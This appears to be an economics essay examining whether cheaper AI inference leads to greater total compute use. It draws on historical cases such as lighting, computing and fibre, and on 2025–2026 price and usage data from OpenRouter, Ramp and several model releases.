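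Wider access explains part of the Victorian peak. Gas pipes were too expensive for many households, but kerosene lamps reached poorer homes from the 1860s and coin-operated gas meters followed in the 1890s. Cheap light also made rooms bright enough for people to work, study and meet in after dark. By the mid-twentieth century those activities were ordinary, and extra light added less to them. Studies from the 1990s suggest a similar contrast between places. Fouquet and Pearson cite a rebound of 50 to 200 percent for lighting in poor rural Indian households, against 5 to 20 percent in a general review of household lighting.

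These elasticities are less precise than they look. Fouquet and Pearson estimated them over overlapping fifty-year periods, which makes it hard to date any change, and they concede that the method could have produced the pattern. The spending totals suggest the same pattern, though.

The Economist's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* treats lighting as a real case of the Jevons paradox. A Babylonian oil lamp gave about 0.06 lumens per watt and a modern LED gives up to 110, and people responded by lighting far more of the world. This shows that people use more light, but it doesn't show that efficiency made them use more energy for lighting, and the evidence from twentieth-century Britain suggests that it did not.

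### Computer spending and saturation

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measured computing power by how long machines take to do standard tasks. His baseline was a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. By that measure, performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, and progress sped up sharply around the Second World War. Drawing on his work, Epoch AI estimates that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold from 1945 to 2006.

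For a long time, demand for computing grew faster than its price fell. Fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed worldwide around 1870, and manufacturers built 780,000 between 1911 and 1920. American spending on computers rose from a negligible amount in 1959 to about 1 percent of GDP by 2000. Computing's share of the economy then shrank over the two decades after the dot-com crash.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly after 2000 and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. Computing's share of GDP had risen as prices fell before 2000, but it then shrank even though prices were still falling.

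Epoch AI suggests saturation as the explanation. When many offices and homes had no computer, price cuts brought in new buyers. Once nearly everyone who wanted a computer had one, further cuts mostly meant that people paid less for a replacement or got a much faster one for the same money. New products such as smartphones restarted this process for a while, but they had to arrive quickly or be very valuable to keep computing's share rising. The explanation is reasonable, but 2000 is an awkward starting year because some spending at the height of the boom went to projects that soon failed. Saturation in this sense also limits spending rather than the amount of computation, since people with faster machines performed far more computation than before.

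The share has recently risen again. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026), American businesses invested $149 billion in computers and related equipment in 2023 and $271 billion in 2025, a rise of 82 percent. The bureau's inflation-adjusted series, *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026), rose by 78 percent over the same period, so computer prices rose slightly by official measures. Those measures may miss some gains in performance, as Nordhaus found for earlier decades, but cheaper hardware still seems unlikely to explain the boom. Businesses seem to have found a new use for computers, which is a shift of the demand curve.

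### Data centres in the 2010s

In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that data centres' energy use would double if past trends continued. Their energy use grew by 24 percent from 2005 to 2010 and by 4 percent over the next four years, according to later analyses cited in *Sustainable Computing* (Bashir, Irwin and colleagues, 2022). The most optimistic study cited there estimates that data centres' capacity grew sixfold from 2010 to 2018 while their energy use rose by only 6 percent. If so, energy use per unit of capacity fell by more than 80 percent. Other studies of the period reached very different totals.

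Much of the gain came from moving work out of small company server rooms and into cloud providers' large data centres, which keep their machines busier and waste less power. At Google's data centres, cooling and other overheads add about 10 percent to the energy that the computing equipment uses, compared with an industry average of 57 percent. Bashir and colleagues point out that a company can make this move only once. They report that small facilities still used nearly 20 percent of data-centre energy, so some of the saving remained, but most had already been made. Chips were also improving more slowly. Their peak energy efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years after that.

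Demand did not slow down to match. *The environmental impact of ICT*, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that growth in electricity use accelerated around 2017 to about 12 percent a year, and attributes this to cloud services, online media and AI. Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2024) report in *Carbon Connect* that electricity use at Google, Meta and Microsoft grew by 25 percent a year from 2015 to 2021. That figure overstates growth in the sector as a whole, because some of the increase came from work the three companies took over from less efficient facilities.

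Neither the flat years nor the later growth shows how large any rebound was. Electricity is only one of the costs of running a data centre, so using less of it per operation can explain only part of the sixfold growth in capacity. Streaming video and social media would have needed more servers anyway. The decade is better evidence of how long efficiency gains can offset growing demand. They kept energy use almost level for years while demand grew rapidly, but stopped doing so when the easiest gains were nearly used up. Algorithmic progress in AI could similarly hold down compute use for a while and then slow.

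### The fibre glut

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies began to send many colours of light through one optical fibre at once, each carrying its own data. According to the newsletter Divergent Compute's *Jevons or DWDM?*, this multiplied the capacity of existing fibre by ten to a hundred, just as the industry was spending half a trillion borrowed dollars on laying more. Internet traffic kept growing through the crash that followed, but revenue per strand collapsed. The newsletter puts the loss to shareholders at more than $2 trillion.

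If a cable earns $100 million a year, and traffic then grows eightfold while competition between owners with spare capacity cuts the price of carrying data to one twentieth, the cable will earn $40 million. Its owner must still repay loans taken out in the expectation of $100 million or more a year. In the Jevons argument, traffic corresponds to tokens and strands of fibre correspond to chips. Traffic grew, but each strand could carry so much more of it that many strands went unused and owners had little reason to lay new ones.

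Divergent Compute proposes to test AI for the same problem by asking whether revenue grows more than tenfold when the price of AI falls tenfold. This test is far too strict, since usage would have to grow more than a hundredfold. If better software lets the same chips produce ten times as many tokens, and the owner sells them all at a tenth of the old price, revenue is unchanged and the investment pays off as planned. Revenue has to cover the cost of the chips, but it doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of tokens they can produce.

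A glut of AI chips would probably also be shorter than the fibre glut. Lee and colleagues give a typical life of three years for servers and ten for fibre cable, so owners of unused chips would have less time for demand to catch up before the chips became obsolete.

### What AI has in common with these cases

Efficiency raised total use where many people still lacked the technology, as in mines without engines and homes without gas. It saved resources where buyers already had most of what they wanted, as with driving today and lighting after 1900. Fibre differs from both cases because customers wanted more every year, but the technology improved faster than they could use it.

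AI shares some of the features that made Victorian coal and light unusual. It has many possible uses, and new ones, such as coding agents, keep appearing. Compute is also a large part of the cost of producing a token, so a better algorithm can lower the price substantially, unlike a more efficient cooling system. When chips are scarce, those that one developer no longer needs go to another, much as oil saved in one country gets burned elsewhere.

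Ordinary computing reached saturation even though it substituted for labour. In 1909 the Burroughs company advertised that its adding machine let a clerk finish a column of figures in a sixth of the time, and electronic computers later took over nearly all such work. Spending on computers still peaked at around 1 percent of GDP, because once arithmetic was cheap, people spent most of their money on things that arithmetic could not provide. The main reason to expect AI to escape this saturation is that it may substitute for labour too. It can do a much wider range of work than earlier computers, so the ceiling on spending should be higher. How much higher depends on how much more of that work people will want as its price falls, and these precedents are not enough to predict that.

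We also can't infer from rapid growth now how long it will last. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the price elasticity of demand for light was 1.6 in the 1880s and fell below one within about twenty years.

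## How fast has AI become cheaper?

According to the best recent estimates, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen roughly 5- to 13-fold a year. Meanwhile, the cost of using the most capable model available has risen, probably several-fold.

### Tracking the cheapest model that is good enough

The price at fixed capability is the lowest price for a set level of performance on a given date. To measure it, researchers choose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a score on it. They find the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time. The slope gives the annual rate of decline.

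In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, written for Epoch AI, Adamczewski (2025) measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, GPT-4 scored 33 percent in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 beat that score for $0.12. A line fitted to the prices gives a 40-fold fall per year, but the prices did not follow it closely. The lowest price for matching GPT-4's score fell from $6 to $0.50 in one week of early 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku. That score was also a low target, since guessing would earn about 25 percent.

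Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score to be matched. The highest figure is based on only four prices for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. That price fell about 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, and the annual rate assumes that it would have kept falling at the same pace. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

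### From the price of a token to the price of a task

Those estimates use the price per token, which leaves out how many tokens a model needs for each answer. If a new reasoning model costs a fifth as much per token but writes twenty times as many tokens, each answer costs four times as much.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a mock mathematics competition. It fell 4.7-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, but that estimate uses only 13 observations and is statistically compatible with no decline.

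These rates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, on the reasoning that a careful buyer would ignore the rest. With every model included, the decline on GPQA Diamond was 3.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think their rates are lower than Epoch AI's early ones partly because they counted tokens, but also because they used far more models and left out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

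Epoch AI has since measured the cost of a task as well. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Its five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) reports declines of 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics.

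Roodman and Bye's main example shows a much faster price fall than the average. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. (They call it o3, but the release date matches the smaller o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, which they calculate as a 725-fold fall. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in that time.

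Estimates disagree largely because they track performance levels of different ages. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached level falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium until competitors match its performance. Gundlach and colleagues similarly find that costs fall 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The price of using AI for a routine job it has long been able to do is therefore unlikely to keep falling 13-fold a year.

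The decline can also stall. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026), costs on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

### Algorithms, chips and competition

To test the Jevons argument, we need to estimate how much of the price fall came from better algorithms rather than cheaper chips or smaller profit margins.

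Gundlach and colleagues get one by starting with open-weight models. Anyone with enough hardware can sell access to these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. If so, the decline in their prices mostly reflects better technology, and any faster decline among closed models reflects growing competition. Chips of a given performance became about 30 percent cheaper each year, which by itself would make a task 1.4 times cheaper. Whatever remains of the open-weight decline after dividing by 1.4 is the estimate for algorithms. Their results imply the following split, in which the last three rows multiply to give the first:

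| Annual fall in the cost of a given score | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Mock mathematics competition |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Competition (all models divided by open-weight) | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithms (what remains) | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The two estimates for algorithms agree closely, but each is uncertain. The 90 percent interval for the science questions is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The result also depends on which models are included. With every open-weight model included, even those that earlier models had beaten on both score and cost, the decline on the science questions is only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper chips alone should have produced.

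The label "algorithms" for this remainder covers better training data, distillation and designs that use only part of the model for each token, but also anything else that lowers a host's costs or margins. Gundlach and colleagues cite as support a study of energy efficiency by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which measured a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 after allowing for hardware. If that gain took two full years, however, it comes to about 1.8-fold a year, which suggests slower progress.

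Subsidies complicate the split, because a developer that loses money on each token makes AI look cheaper than it is. But a constant subsidy doesn't affect the rate of decline. If subsidies alone explained a 5.3-fold annual fall, a seller that began by charging its full costs would have to charge 19 percent of them after a year and less than 4 percent after two. Independent hosts of open-weight models have little reason to sell at such losses, and their prices on the science questions fell almost as fast as the market's. Subsidies could explain more of the decline on the mathematics questions, because closed models account for much of it.

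The split also changes how strongly demand must respond to lower prices for total compute to rise. If the price of a science answer falls 5.3-fold while the operations needed to produce it fall 3.2-fold, buyers need only 3.2 times as many answers to keep total compute constant. That requires a price elasticity of demand of about 0.7, and the mathematics figures imply about 0.5. At those elasticities, better algorithms alone would reduce total compute, but the extra demand from cheaper chips and thinner margins would offset the reduction. Total compute can therefore hold steady or grow without a Jevons effect.

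### List prices

Developers rarely change the price of a closed model once it is on sale, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in their data. Prices change mainly when new models are released, and in 2023 and 2024 some new models were much cheaper than the ones they replaced. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo cost $15 in November 2023, and GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024.

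Zhu (2026) finds in *The Price of Intelligence* that this changed after January 2025. New models tended to launch at about the same price as the models they surpassed. From then until July 2026, the average posted price per token of models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year, while their capability improved considerably. A buyer who kept switching to a typical current model would have paid about the same per token and got better results.

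Zhu combines scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability and estimates that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. This is far slower than a 13-fold annual fall, which is 92 percent a year. Zhu's estimate covers the whole market, whereas Roodman follows the cheapest way to reach each score. Roodman also looks for savings from shorter reasoning, which don't change the price per token.

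Zhu's slower rate may be closer to many buyers' experience, because they don't search for the cheapest model that passes a test. But it weights all models equally, regardless of how much they are used. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu finds a decline of about 21-fold a year when heavily used models count for more, compared with 7-fold when all models count equally.

Contaminated benchmarks could distort all of these estimates. If a small model's training data includes the test questions, the model scores above its real ability, and capability appears cheaper than it is. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones and found signs consistent with this problem in six. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it lowered the annual price decline from 59 to 32 percent.

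Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that most models score near the maximum. Small differences in score may then hide large differences in ability, and a cheap model can match an expensive one on the test but fail at harder work. The cost of reaching such a score is still a fair measure of the price of the tasks on the test, but a poor guide to the price of everything the expensive model could do.

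Zhu finds no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price in the first seven months of 2026, and models already on sale kept almost exactly the same list prices. This seems to conflict with the 83 percent fall in the average price paid on OpenRouter between January and mid-November. Some of that fall may have come after July, and some buyers probably switched to cheaper models. Martindale (2026) reported in September, in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, that mid-tier models offered 90 percent of a flagship's capability at one-sixth of the cost. Discounts may also have lowered the average. Sellers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, and coding agents send the same text many times. If such text makes up a growing share of tokens, the average price paid falls even when every list price stays the same.

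### The rising cost of the best model

Frontier cost is the cost of doing a task with the most capable models available at a given date. Gundlach and colleagues measured it as the cost of running each record-setting model on the same benchmark, and found that it rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This range is rough because they identified only five to seven such models per benchmark.

Costs rose because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. Improving them even slightly can take much more computation. In a hypothetical case from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, so the best available answer costs ten times as much as before.

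AI's progress depended more on this extra spending in some subjects than in others. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, and models below a tight price limit nearly stopped improving. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software engineering. The researchers suggest that those subjects gained more from reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without making it more expensive to run.

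Two hypothetical customers can start with the same AI bill and end up with very different ones. The first is an office that sends an AI a million tokens of routine questions each month. It needs a model as good as GPT-4 was in March 2023, when it scored 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. According to Epoch AI's data, the lowest price for that standard was $37.50 in March 2023, $15 that November, $2.19 in May 2024 and $0.18 in February 2025. The second is a research group that starts with the same bill for a batch of hard science problems but always uses the best model. Suppose its costs triple each year, the low end of the range from Gundlach and colleagues, and the best model costs $15 per million tokens after two years.

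| | At the start | After about two years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: price per million tokens | $37.50 | $0.18 | 1/208 |
| Office: tokens per month | 1 million | 1 million | none |
| Office: monthly bill | $37.50 | $0.18 | 1/208 |
| Research group: price per million tokens | $37.50 | $15 | 1/2.5 |
| Research group: tokens per month | 1 million | 22.5 million | 22.5 times as many |
| Research group: monthly bill | $37.50 | $337.50 | 9 times as much |

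The research group pays nine times as much for the same set of problems, even though its tokens are cheaper. If its bill grew 18-fold a year, it would be more than $12,000. Some of the increase may be a premium for having the best model, so the group's compute use may have grown more slowly than its bill.

A firm with one job of each kind would pay about $338 in total, up from $75, and the 208-fold saving on the routine job would hardly affect that total. A firm with more than eight routine jobs for every frontier job would spend less than before, unless it found enough new work for the cheap model.

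## How much more do buyers use when tokens become cheaper?

Over a few weeks, a one-percent fall in token prices probably raises total token use by less than one percent. Over all of 2026, use grew much faster than prices fell, but better models, coding agents and new customers account for an unknown share of that growth. In the simplest case, better algorithms raise total compute use only if a one-percent fall in price raises token use by more than one percent (an elasticity above one).

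### Hosts that sell the same model

Demirer and colleagues estimated their elasticity of 1.11 by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model. They could not do this for closed models, because sellers charge almost the same price for them everywhere. The 2025 data come from OpenRouter, and each of the 32,539 observations is the number of tokens one host processed with one model on one day.

Demirer and colleagues made the comparison stricter in steps, each time allowing for differences in the hosts' speed, response delay and maximum prompt length:

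| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Date and model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Model on each date, and each host's usual sales of that model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The figure of 0.55 is too low because it compares different models, and good models tend to be both expensive and popular. Comparing hosts of the same model raises the figure to 1.08, but a cheap host may also be more reliable or better known. The final version therefore uses only changes over time. It measures whether a host that cuts its price gains sales compared with other hosts of the same model on the same days.

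The estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the response is also automatic, because when customers don't choose a host, OpenRouter's software picks one for them, partly by price.

An elasticity for one host also overstates the elasticity of the market. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10 percent and its sales rise to 111 million, while the other's fall to 92 million as customers switch. The first host's elasticity is about 1.1, but total use rises by only 3 million tokens a day. If both hosts cut their prices by 10 percent, each gains 11 million tokens a day from its own cut and loses 8 million to the other's. Total use then rises by 3 percent, for an elasticity of about 0.3. Customers can switch between models too, so the elasticity for AI as a whole should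 be lower than for any single model.

Demirer and colleagues therefore count their result as evidence against a short-run Jevons effect. The market's elasticity is probably below 1.11, but they did not estimate it, so we don't know how far below.

They don't rule out a larger response in the long run, since firms take time to adjust, and they consider the rapid growth of OpenRouter's traffic consistent with one. But the average price its customers paid was fairly stable in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Customers were getting more capable models at similar prices, so a lower average price per token can't explain that year's growth, though a lower price for a given capability may.

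Model launches suggest that low prices can enlarge the market, at least on OpenRouter. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. By contrast, use of Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without visibly displacing other models, as did use of Grok Code Fast 1, which a popular coding app offered free. But Demirer and colleagues looked at only about twenty days on either side of each launch, and some of the new customers may have come from other services.

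*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student study at New York University, estimated an elasticity of 0.78 from weekly data between August 2025 and February 2026. Lisk wanted to include closed models, but the prices of individual models hardly changed, so the study combines models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models or its budget models, whose average prices do change. A product's average price also falls when customers switch to a cheaper model within it, so Lisk uses only the price changes that can be predicted from the number and quality of competing models. This method requires the strong assumption that competitors affect a product's sales only through its price and its share among similar products.

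The estimate also depends on a guess about customers who buy elsewhere. Lisk assumed the whole market was twice the size of OpenRouter's. If it were 1.5 times the size, the elasticity would be 1.10.

Even the 0.78 includes much switching between products. Lisk's coefficients imply that if every price on OpenRouter fell by one percent at once, total use would rise by only about 0.1 percent. That estimate is probably too low for AI as a whole, because the model fixes the size of the market each week and so leaves out uses that cheaper tokens would create over time. But it shows that demand for one product can be much more elastic than demand across a market.

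### The GPT-5.6 discounts

Buyers responded strongly to a much larger price change in the summer of 2026. On July 9, OpenAI launched three models, the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenRouter sold Terra and Luna at half price from July 27 to August 14. On July 30, OpenAI also cut Terra's list price by 20 percent and Luna's by 80 percent (Willison, 2026). LLM Gateway, another service that sells developers access to models, recorded Luna's input price falling from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens and Terra's from $2.50 to $2.00, while Sol's stayed at $5.00.

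Halving the new list prices left customers paying 60 percent less than the launch price for Terra and 90 percent less for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* (2026) compares daily use during the offer with the weeks before it. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, as if the July 30 prices had applied throughout:

| Model | Price cut | Daily tokens | Daily spending | Naive elasticity |
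|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times as many | 1.4 times as much | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times as many | 2.2 times as much | 1.9 |
| Sol | none | 1.1 times as many | 1.1 times as much | – |

The elasticities are naive because they attribute the whole rise in use to price. Terra and Luna were less than three weeks old when the offer began, and use of a new model normally grows as customers test and adopt it. To check for this, OpenRouter compares them with Sol, which launched on the same day but was not discounted. Use of Sol hardly rose, but the comparison is imperfect because the discounts may have drawn some customers away from Sol.

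It is harder to tell how much of the extra use was new. Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and other OpenAI models lost 1.9, so OpenRouter concludes that about three quarters of the gain came from competitors.

But shares add up to 100 percent, so competitors can lose share without losing any use. Suppose OpenRouter handles 1,000 tokens, 7 of them from Terra and Luna. If customers then use 77 more tokens from those two models and as many as before from every other model, the two models' share rises from 0.7 percent to 7.8 percent (84 of 1,077 tokens). The other models' share falls by about seven points, even though their use hasn't changed.

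OpenRouter's token counts are more informative. Use of most other companies' models rose gently during the offer, although use of Anthropic's did not. Much of the extra use therefore seems to have been new to OpenRouter, though competitors might have grown faster without the discounts. It was not necessarily new overall, because the half-price offer applied only to purchases through OpenRouter, which gave anyone buying directly from OpenAI a reason to move existing work to OpenRouter.

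When the offer ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, yet daily use over the next six days was 38 percent higher than during the offer. Only 32 percent of the customers who had tried the models during the offer used them afterwards. OpenRouter wrote on X that the rise was "mostly thanks to a few whales". Some large customers may have tested the models during the offer and then started using them in earnest. If so, they responded to the price cut after several weeks, partly after it had ended, and a study of day-to-day changes would have missed their response.

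The discounts also tested the effect of price more than the effect of efficiency. OpenAI said that work by its own AI had helped cut the cost of serving a model by 20 percent and raise the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent. Even if these gains multiply, they would account for a price cut of only about 30 percent, so much of Luna's 80 percent cut must have come from other savings or a lower profit margin. To the extent that OpenAI accepted a lower margin, each Luna token took as much compute as before, and the model's total compute use rose as fast as its token count. If an efficiency gain had lowered the price by 90 percent, the same number of tokens would have used much less compute.

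### OpenRouter's growth in 2026

Between early January and late November 2026, paid token use on OpenRouter grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). The average price per token fell by 84 percent. If the whole rise in use were a response to this fall, the elasticity would be

log(52) / log(52/8.4) ≈ 2.2

This would be a strong Jevons effect if the price had fallen entirely because each token needed less compute. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) gives an even higher figure of 6.8 in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, but that figure relies on a 21-fold rise in OpenRouter spending, far more than OpenRouter reports.

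Much of the growth came from agents. OpenRouter classifies each customer's access key by its pattern of use, such as how often it is used to call tools and how quickly requests follow one another. Keys classified as agents accounted for 19 percent of all tokens in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026. In October, their average request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for keys classified as people. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step, so 99 percent of agents' tokens were input.

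Hosts charge less for repeated text because they can cache, or store, the result of processing it the first time. On OpenRouter, an ordinary input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much. A customer who sends 3,000 ordinary input tokens and receives 500 output tokens pays an average of about 11 times the cached price per token. Suppose the same customer then runs an agent whose request uses 80,000 cached tokens, 5,200 ordinary input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The average falls to less than twice the cached price. That is a drop of more than 80 percent even though no price has changed, and the request costs four times as much as the first one.

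Low prices for cached text also encourage people to run more agents, but OpenRouter's figures do not separate this effect from the effect of agents' improved abilities.

The move to open-weight models also lowered the average price. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 percent in the week of November 23, 2026, while closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending. These shares imply that a token from a closed model costs around ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. If closed models had cost $1.00 per million tokens and open-weight models $0.10 throughout, the change in shares alone would have reduced the average price by 59 percent.

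A customer who gets equally good results from the open-weight model saves money and may well use more tokens as a result. This belongs in the demand curve for AI work. But the new tokens may take less compute than the old ones, and some of them replace tokens the customer was already buying.

OpenRouter also gained customers from other services. Its token use in the week of November 9 was about 39 times what it had been a year earlier. Dubach reports that use of Google's models through Google's own developer service grew only 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. Google may have lost ground to competitors, but OpenRouter almost certainly grew faster than the market. If total paid use had risen only 4.6-fold while prices fell by 84 percent, the naive elasticity would be 0.8 instead of 2.2.

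### The stall in spending

Since early October, spending on OpenRouter has hardly grown while token use has continued to rise rapidly. Ramp, which provides company credit cards and expense software, found the same pattern among its customers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's lead economist, reports that customers' AI spending rose by 1.65 percent in October while the average price per token fell by 21 percent in a month. These figures imply that token use rose by about 29 percent.

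| Source and period | Token use | Spending | Average price | Naive elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, early January to late November | 52 times | 8.4 times | −84% | 2.2 |
| OpenRouter, latest four-week comparison to mid-November | +39% | 0% | −28% | 1.0 |
| Ramp, October compared with September | +29% | +1.65% | −21% | 1.1 |

OpenRouter's quarterly measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to November 16, according to EconoTimes. At 1.2, token use still rises when prices fall, but growth in spending is near zero. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) instead describes the elasticity itself as falling ever closer to zero, a level at which token use would not have risen at all when prices fell.

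The measure's decline does not show that buyers have become less sensitive to price. Suppose the true elasticity stays at 0.8 and better models raise demand by 50 percent every quarter, regardless of price. In a quarter when prices fall by 10 percent, use rises by 63 percent and the naive elasticity is 4.6. In a quarter when prices fall by 50 percent, use rises by 161 percent and the naive elasticity is 1.4. Buyers are equally sensitive to price in both quarters, but the larger price cut gives a figure closer to the true elasticity.

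Prices fell faster in the second half of the year. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the average price Ramp's customers paid had fallen by 41 percent between March and early September. The 21 percent drop in October came on top of that. Phillips (2026) points out in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no single price covers all activity. But an index from Silicon Data, which tracks the market for compute, also fell.

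Even so, Ramp's measure of AI spending grew by 42 percent in July and then barely grew in August and September, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written digest of a TechCrunch story. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Silicon Data's index of spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, and quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who called it "Jevons paradox in action". By October, according to 许's Chinese report *AI交易裂缝扩大* ("Cracks in the AI trade widen"), Slok suspected that demand for compute might be unlimited only when compute was nearly free.

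The stall partly reflects the decisions of a small number of companies. Among Ramp's customers, one percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported what the median firm in that group spent per employee in July. By October the figure was $10,200, compared with $16.32 for the median firm among all Ramp's customers. Most of the heavy spenders are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so a change in funding or fashion could affect many of them at once.

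Google's token counts cover much more activity, but they don't include prices. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month across all its products in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a 330-fold increase. Dubach reports that the count grew 6.7-fold in the second year, which implies roughly 50-fold growth in the first. The total includes AI features in products such as search, where users don't pay by the token, so it partly reflects how widely Google has chosen to add AI to its products.

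Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence that spending can rise when AI becomes cheaper. It grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tunguz's account of the company's S-1, the filing US companies make before selling shares to the public. Much of this came from existing customers, who spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Tunguz also notes that Anthropic's quarterly sales growth jumped from 48 to 132 percent after its Opus 4.5 model reduced the cost of a task in November 2025, and infers an elasticity well above one. But sales might have accelerated even without the lower cost, because Opus 4.5 was also a better model than its predecessor and customers were adopting coding agents at the time.

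According to SnipVote, the filing also attributes a reduction of about $600 million in revenue growth to price cuts. If this refers to the first half of 2026, it is less than 4 percent of revenue. A company can calculate such a figure by multiplying the price cut by the tokens it was already selling, which leaves out any extra use that the lower price attracted. The $600 million would suggest an elasticity below one only if it is a net loss after counting the extra sales.

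Anthropic's growth came in the first half of the year, before the stall, so it does not conflict with Ramp's autumn figures. Ramp's customers spent 0.5 percent more on Anthropic's tokens in October than in September, and 2.1 percent more on OpenAI's.

### Fixed budgets and slow new uses

A simple explanation for the stall is that buyers have fixed budgets. In Dubach's example, a bank's head of operations has $2 million for AI contract review when the vendor cuts its prices to a tenth. The bank can review ten times as many contracts for the same money, but the head of operations would struggle to persuade the finance department to spend more on a product that had become cheaper. Spending stays at $2 million and token use rises tenfold. This is an elasticity of one, close to what OpenRouter and Ramp recorded in the autumn.

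In the first half of the year, Anthropic's existing customers were spending several times as much as before, which fixed budgets can't explain. Companies that had just discovered coding agents evidently found the extra money. More plausibly, budgets tightened after this rapid growth, and OpenRouter suggests that developers and businesses may have begun to manage their AI costs more urgently. A Chinese report on OpenRouter's data, 中财网's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), adds that large companies tended to keep the savings, while growing companies whose products centre on AI used more.

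Companies also renew their budgets, so a manager who can't ask for more money in October may be able to ask in January, with a list of things that cheaper AI has made worthwhile. If budgets are the main constraint, spending should rise in steps as companies set new ones. If spending stays flat well into 2027 while prices keep falling, buyers are probably running out of work they consider worth paying for.

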